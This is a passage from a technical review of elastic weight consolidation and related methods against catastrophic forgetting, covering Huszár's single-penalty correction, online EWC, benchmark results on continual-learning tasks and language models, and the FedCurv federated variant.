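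$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_A}{2}\sum_i F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2 + \frac{\lambda_B}{2}\sum_i F_{B,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{B,i}^*)^2$$

Huszár objected that this counts task A twice. Training on task B already included a penalty for moving away from $\theta_A^*$, so $\theta_B^*$ is a compromise between the two tasks. The penalty around $\theta_B^*$ therefore pulls the weights partly towards A's solution, and the penalty around $\theta_A^*$ pulls them there again.

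### Huszár's single penalty

The Bayesian argument for two tasks extends to a third. The posterior from A and B becomes the prior for C:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B, D_C) = \log p(D_C \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) + \text{constant}$$

The learner no longer has task A's data, but it does have an approximation to the second term on the right, which is the objective it minimised during task B:

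$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) \approx L_B(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_A F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2 + \text{constant}$$

This function has its minimum at $\theta_B^*$, because that is where training on task B ended. A Taylor expansion around $\theta_B^*$ therefore has no first-order term. Its second derivative has two parts, $\lambda_B F_{B,i}$ from task B's loss and $\lambda_A F_{A,i}$ from the penalty, which curves equally everywhere. If $S_i$ is the sum of these two parts, the objective for task C becomes

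$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{B,i}^*)^2, \qquad S_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}$$

Repeating the step for each new task always gives a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with importance values summed over all earlier tasks. The old anchor $\theta_A^*$ is no longer needed because it already influenced $\theta_B^*$. The learner stores one anchor value and one importance value per weight, however many tasks there are.

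Separate penalties could also fit into that much memory, because their sum is a single quadratic. This quadratic has the same curvature as Huszár's penalty and differs only in its centre, which is the importance-weighted average of the old anchors.

### Three tasks and one weight

Suppose a network has one weight, and three tasks have losses of curvature 1 that are lowest at 0, 3 and 6:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2, \qquad L_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 6)^2$$

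Training on all three together would end at their average, 3. With $\lambda = 1$ throughout, training on A ends at 0, and training on B with a penalty around 0 ends halfway, at 1.5. For task C, the single penalty has stiffness 2 and its anchor at 1.5. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$(\theta - 6) + 2(\theta - 1.5) = 0, \qquad \theta = 3$$

With separate penalties around 0 and 1.5, the condition is

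$$(\theta - 6) + (\theta - 0) + (\theta - 1.5) = 0, \qquad \theta = 2.5$$

| Penalty during task C | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, anchor at 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Separate, anchors at 0 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.125 | 6.125 | 9.375 |
| Separate, anchors at 0 and 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

The result of 2.5 is a weighted average of the three optima, with weights of 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/3 for C. The bias gets worse in longer sequences of this kind. With separate penalties, the first task keeps a weight of 1/2 however many tasks follow. After ten tasks, the ninth has only 1/90 and the tenth has 1/10. The single penalty gives each of the ten tasks a weight of 1/10.

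The last row of the table uses Huszár's correction, which keeps separate penalties but moves their centres. Task B's centre should be the point that, combined with A's penalty, would have produced $\theta_B^*$:

$$\tilde{\theta}_{B,i} = \frac{(\lambda_A F_{A,i} + \lambda_B F_{B,i})\,\theta_{B,i}^* - \lambda_A F_{A,i}\,\theta_{A,i}^*}{\lambda_B F_{B,i}}$$

(Huszár's printed formula omits $\lambda_B$ from the denominator, which makes no difference when $\lambda_B = 1$.) In the example this gives $(2 \times 1.5 - 0)/1 = 3$, task B's own optimum, so the bias disappears.

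Corrected centres take more memory than the single penalty, but they let a learner return to an old dataset. The learner can drop that dataset's penalty, train on the data as if for the first time, and compute a new penalty at the current weights. A learner with only the single penalty can't remove one dataset's contribution, so training on the same examples again would count them twice. Each corrected penalty also approximates its own task's loss, so it can give a rough running estimate of how much of that task the network has forgotten. A related problem arises in FedCurv, where clients exchange weights trained under one another's penalties.

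### The reply and the effect of tuning

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with the letter *Reply to Huszár: The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS was later surprised that a method with a single penalty had outperformed EWC, cited the letter, and called the comparison "still in debate".

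Huszár's objection is to the derivation, so good experimental results don't answer it. He had also pointed out that a search over $\lambda$ can hide the bias in experiments, because a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks partly offsets the extra weight on early ones.

In the example, training with separate penalties and one shared $\lambda$ of about 0.71 ends at 3. But this correction depends on the order of the tasks. If the optima arrive in the order 0, 6, 3, the same $\lambda$ gives 2.27, while the single penalty with $\lambda = 1$ still gives 3.

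Tuning a separate $\lambda$ for each task is more flexible. In this example, setting $\lambda_A = 0$ and $\lambda_B = 2$ during task C makes the separate penalties equal to the single one. But in a real network, each $\lambda$ applies to many weights. If a weight matters only to task B, there is no double counting to correct, and doubling $\lambda_B$ would constrain it too strongly. Huszár therefore seems right about the mathematics, and both sides can be right about the experiments. Tuned results on a few task orders are weak evidence that the bias is harmless.

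The single penalty also has a weakness, because it uses importance values computed at $\theta_A^*$ as if they still described task A's loss around $\theta_B^*$. Strictly, they should be recomputed at the new weights, which would require task A's data. Huszár's note reported no experiments, so it left open how much this matters in a nonlinear network.

### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, tested the single penalty and added a way to forget. Three members of this DeepMind team had also worked on the original EWC paper. Their version, online EWC, uses a decay factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. After task $k$, it updates a running total of the importance values:

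$$F_i^{(k)} = \gamma\,F_i^{(k-1)} + F_{k,i}$$

The next task's penalty has stiffness $\gamma F_i^{(k)}$ and is anchored at the latest weights, so each earlier task's contribution is multiplied by $\gamma$ with every new task. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first task's contribution is about 8% of its original value while the network learns the fiftieth. If every task contributes the same amount, the stiffness levels off at 19 times that amount instead of growing without limit.

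In the three-task example, decay shifts the result towards the most recent optimum. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 gives a final weight of 3.10, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives 4.29. Schwarz and colleagues call this graceful forgetting, as opposed to catastrophic forgetting, and argue that a network of fixed size has to forget something to make room. They introduced $\gamma$ for tasks that the network visits more than once, as a rough way to discount what it had stored about a task on the previous visit. The learner doesn't need task labels for this, but it does have to notice that the task has changed.

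They also rescaled each task's Fisher values to a common size. An agent whose choices are nearly deterministic tends to have larger Fisher values, since a small change in its weights changes its predictions more. Without rescaling, games that the agent plays this way would get more protection than others. The rescaling is a practical choice, since the Bayesian derivation gives no reason to protect all tasks equally.

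Schwarz and colleagues compared the two versions on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using each of 50 alphabets as a task. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, in percent, with the standard deviation over random task orders.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.20 ± 4.6 | 60.74 ± 3.8 | 217,000 |
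| EWC, separate penalties | 67.32 ± 4.7 | 75.96 ± 3.2 | 11,100,000 |
| Online EWC | 69.99 ± 3.2 | 79.15 ± 1.9 | 446,000 |

Separate networks trained for each alphabet reached 88.34%. Online EWC did slightly better than EWC, but the differences are about the size of the standard deviations. The settings were chosen for the best result after five passes, which makes the one-pass comparison less informative. Online EWC used much less memory, although merging EWC's penalties into one quadratic would have removed most of that difference.

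In another test, a very small network with untuned settings learned five versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate penalties, which keep the old anchors, gave higher accuracy than online EWC. With 10,000 steps, they made the most recent tasks harder to retain. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that online EWC is often the better choice when training converges and the weights can satisfy all the penalties. This fits the derivation, which assumes that each task ends at a minimum. When training stops early, the latest weights summarize the earlier tasks poorly.

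### Why accumulated penalties slow new learning

Every protected task adds to the stiffness of the weights it used. Rearranging EWC's update rule shows what this does to training:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda F_i)\,\theta_i + \eta\lambda F_i\,\theta_i^* - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Each training step mixes the current weight with its anchor. *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) shows that, over many steps, this mixing lowers the learning rate of important weights, but also makes training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and often unstable. Adding up importance values across tasks makes the instability worse. If every task adds 0.1 to $\eta\lambda F_i$, the total reaches 2, the limit for stable training, after 20 tasks. The decay in online EWC prevents this if $\gamma$ is small enough.

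Schwarz and colleagues measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after training on one to five others. The table gives its score as a percentage of the score of a network trained only on that game.

| Earlier games | No penalty | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 55 | 53 |
| 2 | 125 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 117 | 53 | 49 |
| 4 | 105 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 98 | 54 | 57 |

They take this as evidence that accumulated Fisher penalties restrict the weights too much. But the score had already fallen by almost half after one earlier game and hardly changed after that, which a single strong penalty explains better than accumulation does. The effect also depends on the tasks. On a set of similar 3D mazes, earlier training with online EWC helped the network learn a new maze, though less than earlier training without a penalty did.

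Progress & Compress uses two networks. The first learns the new task without any penalty and can draw on features from the second, which holds the old skills. The second then learns to imitate the first, while online EWC protects the old skills. The first network scored 125% to 129% on the new Atari games when it was reset before each one. This approach separates learning from storage but doesn't add storage capacity, because the second network's size is fixed.

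Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, calculate how quickly that room runs out in a simple case. A network with $M$ fixed random hidden features must associate one random pattern after another with a random answer, and each pattern is a task. Only the $M$ output weights can change. Each task adds about $1/M$ to every output weight's importance, so after $t$ tasks the stiffness is $t/M$. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty then gives an update that removes only this fraction of the error on the new pattern:

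$$\frac{1}{t/M + 1} = \frac{M}{M + t}$$

With 100 features, the network corrects half of the error after 100 tasks and a tenth after 900. When the number of tasks $t$ is large, this fraction falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is a power law. A larger network delays the decline but does not prevent it.

With $M = 1$ and $t = 2$ the fraction is 1/3, which is task C's share in the three-task example. The decline therefore comes from giving equal importance to tasks that share the same few weights, not from a defect in the single penalty. Under those conditions, each new task can have only a small influence on the result. Decay increases the influence of new tasks by reducing that of old ones.

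Raghunathan and colleagues propose letting the network grow. Their method, NORACL, adds hidden units when a layer's units produce nearly independent outputs and the Fisher values for the current task are high, which together indicate that the layer is full. The new units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's predictions, and with importance values of zero, so they can learn freely.

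Their experiments with online EWC show that the need for extra capacity depends on how much the tasks have in common. This table gives average accuracy in percent for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed size.

| Weights | Permuted MNIST, ten tasks | Split MNIST, odd or even, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12,700 | 44.0 | 71.6 |
| 25,400 | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| 50,800 | 76.0 | 70.0 |

On Permuted MNIST, where shuffling the pixels destroys the features that tasks could share, each doubling of the network raised accuracy by about 16 points, but size made little difference on Split MNIST. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found a similar pattern by comparing the Fisher values of different tasks. When the tasks used very different pixel shuffles, the network used separate weights in its early layers but still shared those near the output. NORACL's two-layer networks likewise grew mostly in the first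 layer on Permuted MNIST.

On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, the growing one-layer network reached 79.9% with 47,600 weights. In a longer test, Raghunathan and colleagues started with two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on 50 shuffled versions. NORACL finished with the highest accuracy, about 48%, ahead of a fixed network that started at NORACL's largest final size. They acknowledge that a large fixed network would probably beat both if its designer knew how many tasks to expect.

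The experiments do not test the power law directly. The theory adds up the Fisher values, but in the experiments each new task contributes 10% to a moving average, which can't grow without limit. The diagonal penalty may also use up the network's capacity faster than necessary. Ritter and colleagues, whose penalty accounts for interactions between weights within each layer, stayed above 90% on a sequence of the same length. Their network was somewhat larger, but probably not by enough to explain a difference of more than 40 points.

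## Results when one network learns tasks in sequence

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced EWC with experiments on handwritten digits and Atari games, where it did far better than ordinary training. Later tests have been less favourable, partly because the network has to infer more at test time and partly because EWC is compared with stronger methods. The choice of $\lambda$ matters in all of these tests, because tuning it normally requires examples from old tasks, which EWC is supposed to do without.

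### Shuffled digits

Each digit task was a version of MNIST with its own fixed shuffle of the pixels. Shuffling made the digits unreadable to people but no harder for the network to learn, because a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 20 epochs on each of three tasks, without returning to earlier data.

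With plain SGD, accuracy on task A dropped when training on B began and kept dropping during C. The equal (L2) penalty and EWC both protected A, but only EWC left the network enough freedom to learn B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on a longer sequence of shuffled tasks. Earlier work using dropout and similar methods had handled only two such tasks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings and reported the best. Dropout did not scale to longer sequences, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

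This comparison used validation images from old tasks, though not their training images. To give dropout its best chance, the program measured validation error on every shuffle seen so far, stopped training when that error kept rising, and restored the weights with the lowest average error. The paper's list of MNIST settings does not include $\lambda$.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also examined whether EWC gives each task its own weights. They scaled each task's Fisher values to sum to 1 and measured how far the two sets coincide. For diagonal matrices, their measure reduces to

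$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i}\,\hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

The overlap measure is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if they give every weight the same relative importance. When the tasks differed only in a shuffled 8 × 8 square at the centre of the image, a network with six hidden layers used similar weights for both tasks in every layer. When the shuffled square covered 26 × 26 of the 28 × 28 pixels, the network used separate weights in its early layers and shared weights in its later ones.

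### Ten Atari games

The Atari experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the screen as input and estimates the future score for each joystick action. Each run drew ten games at random from 19 that a separate DQN could play at human level. The network played the games in long blocks in random order, and a game could return later. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scaled each game's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, and capped it at 1, for a maximum total of 10. They averaged over ten sets of games with four random seeds each.

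The agent had several components besides the penalty. It recognised the current game by itself, using a simple statistical model of the screen for each game and adding a new model when none of the existing ones fitted. It kept a separate memory of recent play for each game and trained on samples from it, which is a short-term form of replay. Each layer also had a few numbers of its own for every game. For game $c$, unit $i$ computed

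$$y_i = g_i^c\left(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i^c\right)$$

All the games shared the weights $W$, while the gains $g^c$ and biases $b^c$ belonged to one game.

With plain training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games, but its total score was lower than that of ten separate networks. Telling the agent which game it was playing helped only modestly, so task recognition was not the main obstacle.

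Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose $\lambda = 400$ through a search but do not say which scores they used. They tested every agent on all ten games at regular intervals, so they probably considered old games in the search. The result depends on more than the penalty, because the agent also had game-specific parameters in every layer and could relearn a game when it returned.

### A replication, and why shuffled digits are an easy test

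Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. Their network had two hidden layers of 400 units. They could not tell whether the original network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs, but they added it to improve performance. Besides shuffled digits, they tested rotated ones, with ten tasks at angles from 0° to 90°.

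EWC again protected the first task best, sometimes at a small cost to later ones. Over ten shuffled tasks of ten epochs each, however, EWC clearly beat plain training only on the first task, and the averages over all tasks were similar. On ten rotated tasks, EWC did better both on the first task and on average. Accuracy was lower than in the original paper. The replicators suggest that their tuning, network or limited computing power may explain this, but they also wonder whether the 2016 results relied on undisclosed training tricks.

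Cross-validation over values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000 selected 1,000, but the final three-task runs used 10,000 or 20,000, depending on the task. Very large values sometimes made the loss diverge, as expected when $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds its stability limit.

They also copied the original stopping rule, using the test sets of earlier tasks as validation data. Most tasks then trained for only about two epochs, because the error on old tasks began to rise almost at once. The rule stopped training because of forgetting rather than overfitting, so it is itself a defence against forgetting, and it needs old data.

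Shuffled digits are a mild test of interference between tasks. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) report that, in the domain-incremental setting, a network trained on ten shuffles in sequence averaged 78.5% accuracy without protection against forgetting and 94.3% with EWC, compared with 97.6% for joint training. On Split MNIST in the same setting, EWC raised accuracy only from 59.2% to 64.0%.

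The difference comes from how the tasks are built. Shuffling makes the inputs of different tasks unrelated, so the network can give each task its own weights in the early layers. Every task also contains all ten digits, so the output layer always trains on all the answers. Rotated digits share strokes and pixels, which makes interference more likely. Loke and colleagues found that rotations of 0°, 40° and 90° caused more forgetting than shuffles, but rotations of 0°, 10° and 20° did not.

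Shuffled digits can still show when a small network runs out of capacity, as in the NORACL experiments. But according to van de Ven and colleagues, researchers now seldom use shuffled digits for domain-incremental learning because they consider the data too artificial.

### Results in the three settings

Van de Ven and colleagues compared EWC with other methods on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks, in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings.

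| Method | Split MNIST: task | Domain | Class | Split CIFAR-100: task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Separate small networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
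| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

In the task-incremental setting, EWC scored about 15 points higher than plain sequential training on both datasets and came close to joint training. However, van de Ven and colleagues argue that plain sequential training is too weak a baseline here. When they divided the same number of weights among separate small networks, one per task, the result was slightly better than EWC on both datasets. A shared network is therefore worthwhile only if learning one task helps with another, and EWC showed no such benefit.

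EWC scored only about 3 points higher than plain training in the domain-incremental setting, and less than 1 point higher in the class-incremental setting. A network scores 20% on Split MNIST if it recognises only the last two digits and assigns every other image to one of them.

Like EWC, Learning without Forgetting stores no old data. Before each new task, it records the old network's predictions on the new images, then trains the network to keep making those predictions while it learns the new labels. It beat EWC in every column of the table, but it depends on the new images resembling the old ones. On shuffled digits in the domain-incremental setting, van de Ven and Tolias found that it reached 72.6%, worse than using no method to prevent forgetting.

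In van de Ven and Tolias's class-incremental tests, replaying one stored image per class was enough to beat the penalty methods EWC, online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence. On a class-incremental version of shuffled MNIST, in which the network must identify both the digit and the shuffle, EWC reached 25.0% accuracy and online EWC 33.9%, while replay with images from a generative model reached 92% to 96%.

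In these comparisons, van de Ven and Tolias tested a wide range of $\lambda$ values on the test sets of all the tasks, then made 20 new runs with the best one. They did this to give the competitors of generative replay, including EWC, the best possible chance. They acknowledge that it breaks the rule that a learner sees each task once and in order, and that using separate validation sets would break it too. EWC's failure in the class-incremental setting is strong evidence against the method there, because it occurred even with a $\lambda$ chosen using data from every task.

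EWC succeeded in the task-incremental setting, although several earlier papers had reported poor results for it on the same test. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute the difference to the range of penalty strengths they searched, which led them to values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients at the end of each task are tiny, as are the Fisher values, and the penalty needs a larger multiplier. In practice the data used for this search may be missing, so EWC's success is less certain to carry over.

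### Why EWC fails when classes accumulate

According to *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, class-incremental Split MNIST is difficult because the network must learn to choose among ten digits while seeing only two at a time. For example, no training step compares a 1 with a 2.

When the network moves on from the digits 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, every training image is labeled 2 or 3. Each training step therefore tends to raise the scores for 2 and 3 and lower those for 0 and 1, and there are no images of the old digits to counteract this. Suppose that after the first task an image of a 1 gets a score of 8 for "1" and 0 for "0", and that EWC preserves both scores exactly. If later training raises its score for "2" to 12, the network answers 2. But if the tester says that the image comes from the first pair, the network compares only 8 with 0 and answers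 correctly. This is why EWC can score 99% when the tester identifies the pair and 20% when the network must choose among all the digits.

EWC's penalty does not keep the score for "2" low on old images because it barely protects the weights that produce that score. As shown earlier, an example's contribution to the importance of a last-layer weight is proportional to $(p_k - y_k)^2$. While the network learns 0 and 1, it gives "2" almost no probability, so $p_k$ is close to zero, and $y_k$ is zero because "2" is never the correct label. If the program adds the output for "2" only when that digit arrives, those weights get no protection at all.

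Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that preserving what a network learned earlier does not enable it to compare classes that never appeared together. They suggest that such comparisons may require either replay or a stored template for each class. The EWC-DR results described earlier, 45% against 12% for ordinary EWC on CIFAR-100, suggest that better importance values can recover some of the loss. But in that test the network learned half of the classes together at the start, which gave it many of the comparisons that are missing in Split MNIST.

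### Language models

Pre-training a language model on a new language or subject can damage what it already knows, and outside developers rarely have the original training data. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) tested EWC in this situation in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They took the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and trained all its weights on a tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a large collection of web text.

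The researchers treated everything the model had already learned as the old task. They had no data from that earlier training, so they computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained with six values of $\lambda$, from 0 to $10^{12}$, and tested each model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

Without the penalty, average accuracy fell significantly, often below the original model's. Some intermediate values of $\lambda$ preserved English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved Lithuanian performance on five. The model could still solve school mathematics problems only when $\lambda$ was above about $10^6$, probably because the Lithuanian web text contains little mathematics. Its Lithuanian answers also got worse as $\lambda$ rose past $10^9$, and at $10^{12}$ the model barely changed from the original.

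These results suggest that EWC can work on a full language model, but they leave several questions open. Šliogeris and colleagues did not choose $\lambda$ in advance; they judged all six values on the benchmarks that measured the old knowledge. Finding a good value therefore required tests of that knowledge, though not the original training data. They also used MMLU both to compute importance and as one of the seven benchmarks, which favours EWC on that benchmark. They compared EWC with no other method and reported only one learning rate, and a lower one might also have reduced the damage. They acknowledge that using MMLU in place of the original data needs a theoretical justification.

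Many developers avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix $W$, trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to $W$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. The paper adds a Laplace penalty, the same kind as EWC's, to the LoRA weights only, so it needs far fewer importance values.

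*GAIN* (2026) measured this trade-off when GPT-2 Large, an older language model, learned a series of text domains through LoRA. The program estimated Fisher values from 64 text sequences after each domain. The figures are percentage changes in error, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | New domains | Earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | −24.3 | +11.7 |
| LoRA with EWC, $\lambda = 10^4$ | −21.5 | −5.3 |
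| LoRA with EWC, $\lambda = 10^5$ | −14.7 | −11.7 |
| GAIN | −17.3 | −13.4 |

At $\lambda = 10^4$, EWC turned an 11.7% loss on earlier domains into a 5.3% gain, with little loss on new ones. GAIN, the paper's own method, adapts a model through trainable multipliers. It beat the stronger EWC setting on both measures with about a third as many trainable weights. Compared with the milder setting, it was better on old domains but worse on new ones. The experimenters could measure this trade-off only because they could test on the earlier domains. A user without that data would have to guess how a given $\lambda$ balances old domains against new ones.

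The values of $\lambda$ in this literature also vary widely. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5 for its EWC baseline, compared with $10^5$ in *GAIN* and up to $10^{12}$ for Gemma 2. Differences in how each program computes $F_i$ could explain part of this range, but a low fixed value may also make EWC look weaker than it is.

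Developers who still have old data can now replay it more precisely. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and Chen (2026) use a program that decides how much old text to mix in from the model's training record. It gives more replay to sources on which it observes forgetting and increases the share of replay as forgetting appears. This method matched or outperformed both tuned fixed replay mixtures and merging the weights of old and new models. Like EWC, replay has a strength to set, but a program with access to old data can adjust it during training, whereas EWC's $\lambda$ usually stays fixed.

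### Blood flow and brain scans

Scientific models often have to learn from small new datasets. *SLE-FNO* compared methods on a network that predicts the friction of blood against the wall of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, from images of a substance carried by the blood. The first task had 160 training simulations, and each of the next three had eight, with different vessel shapes and flow rates. The table gives scores after all four tasks (1 is perfect) and average forgetting, the drop from the best earlier score.

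| Method | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.192 | 0.864 | 0.473 | 0.542 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.653 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.565 | 0.398 |
| EWC | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.785 | 0.771 | 0.114 |
| Replay, representative examples | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.740 | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.077 |
| LoRA | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.875 | 0 |

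EWC did far better than training with no protection against forgetting. It also did far better than Learning without Forgetting, the reverse of their order in van de Ven and colleagues' tests. EWC had the lowest score of all the methods on the newest task, so it retained earlier tasks but learned new ones more slowly. Replay beat it with only 18 stored simulations, 16 from task A and one each from B and C.

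The scores make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, because the paper converts the relative error $e$ of a prediction into a score with the formula $\exp(-3e/5)$. A score of 0.985 on task A corresponds to an error of about 2.5%, and EWC's final 0.756 to about 47%. Replay's 0.841 corresponds to about 29%, which is also a large error for a tool meant to replace a physical simulation.

LoRA and the paper's own method, which adds one extra layer per task, forgot nothing because they never changed the original weights. In the main comparison, both were given the task identity of each test case, so their advantage resembles that of separate networks in task-incremental learning. Each extra layer increased the number of weights by 1.5% to 4.4%. EWC's anchors and importance values triple the stored numbers during training, but they can be discarded once training ends.

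*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes an EWC-style penalty for networks that estimate a scientific model's hidden parameters from observations. The method is meant for researchers who cannot keep old data. It computes each network weight's importance from unlabelled real data, so it does not need the true parameters.

In medical imaging, conclusions about EWC can reverse depending on the measure used. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct brain scans, first from healthy volunteers and then in four stages that ended with tumour patients. They compared EWC with plain sequential training and with their own method, which freezes the parts of the network that mattered most to earlier stages.

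One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared error across the points of the scan falls tenfold. After the tumour stage, EWC's PSNR on the three earlier groups of patients was 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2 decibels, compared with 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3 for the freezing method. EWC's largest drop in PSNR was 10.2 decibels, against 5.9 for plain training.

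EWC averaged 0.835 on structural similarity, a measure that compares local patterns in the images, slightly above plain training (0.829) and the freezing method (0.810). EWC's importance values come from the reconstruction loss, which was based on structural similarity, so they protect weights that affect structural similarity and may leave those that affect exact intensities free to change.

The fact that the penalty did worse than no penalty also suggests that $\lambda$ did not suit the problem. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives plain sequential training, so a search that included very small values and compared them by PSNR on the earlier patients would have found a setting about as good as no penalty, or better. That search needs scans from the earlier patients, which a hospital may have had to delete.

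### Environments that change gradually

In reinforcement learning, there may be no separate tasks. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* trained simulated bodies to walk or run while their mass drifted up and down. It also trained an agent to find its way through rooms with slippery floors. The agents received no signal that conditions had changed. The comparison included online EWC, which keeps one running penalty, and methods that reset part of the network so that it can keep learning.

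Online EWC beat the resetting methods in both environments, which the paper takes as evidence that forgetting limits these agents more than losing the ability to learn does. But EWC did worse than a method that keeps a chain of copies of each weight, with each copy changing more slowly than the one before it. The fast copies adapt to current conditions, while the slow ones keep older values and pull the fast ones back toward them. The gap between EWC and this method was widest for the most complex bodies. Even with a larger network, the EWC agent did not match the paper's best agent, which combined the chain of copies with a different way of predicting future rewards.

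EWC's fixed anchor seems poorly suited to conditions that drift and return. An agent then benefits from remembering several past states of its weights, but a single quadratic penalty can hold the weights near only one of them.

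## Federated Curvature: applying the penalty between clients

Federated Curvature (FedCurv) treats each client's data as a task and adds a penalty that discourages each client from changing the weights that matter to the others. Shoham and colleagues named it after the curvature of the clients' losses, which the Fisher values approximate.

The penalty helps protect what each client has learned from being overwritten by other clients' training, but it doesn't address data that change over time. *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) therefore classifies FedCurv as a remedy for differences between clients rather than for catastrophic forgetting.

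### The client's loss

Federated learning looks for the weights that minimise the sum of all the clients' losses, but client $s$ can compute only its own, $L_s$. FedCurv stands in for each of the others with the quadratic expansion from the derivation of EWC. The expansion for client $j$ has its centre at $\hat{\theta}_j$, the weights that client $j$ reached at the end of the previous round. Client $s$ therefore minimises

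$$\tilde{L}_s(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j \neq s} \sum_i F_{j,i}\,(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_{j,i})^2$$

Here $F_{j,i}$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$, which client $j$ computed on its own data at $\hat{\theta}_j$. The formula lacks the factor of one half in EWC's penalty, so $\lambda = 1/2$ in FedCurv corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in EWC. At that value, the penalty approximates the sum of the other clients' losses if the Fisher values match the true curvatures.

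If the approximation were exact, every client would minimise the same function and return the same weights, and averaging them would do no harm. The approximation requires $\hat{\theta}_j$ to be close to the minimum of client $j$'s loss. Shoham and colleagues therefore designed the method for many local epochs per round, which bring each client closer to a minimum.

### Two sums instead of everyone's weights

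Taken literally, this loss requires every client to hold the weights and Fisher values of all the others. With 96 clients, that would be 190 sets of numbers, each as large as the model. Shoham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying out the square. For a single weight,

$$\sum_{j \neq s} F_j\,(\theta - \hat{\theta}_j)^2 = \Big(\sum_{j \neq s} F_j\Big)\theta^2 - 2\Big(\sum_{j \neq s} F_j\,\hat{\theta}_j\Big)\theta + \text{constant}$$

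A client needs only the two sums in brackets. The server keeps versions of them that include every client:

$$u = \sum_j F_j, \qquad v = \sum_j F_j\,\hat{\theta}_j$$

Client $s$ then subtracts its own contributions, $F_s$ and $F_s\hat{\theta}_s$. A round of FedCurv has these steps:

1. The server sends each client the shared model, $u$ and $v$.
2. Each client subtracts what it contributed to $u$ and $v$ in the previous round.
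3. Starting from the shared model, the client trains for $E$ local epochs on its own loss plus the penalty.
4. It goes through its data once more to compute the Fisher values at its new weights.
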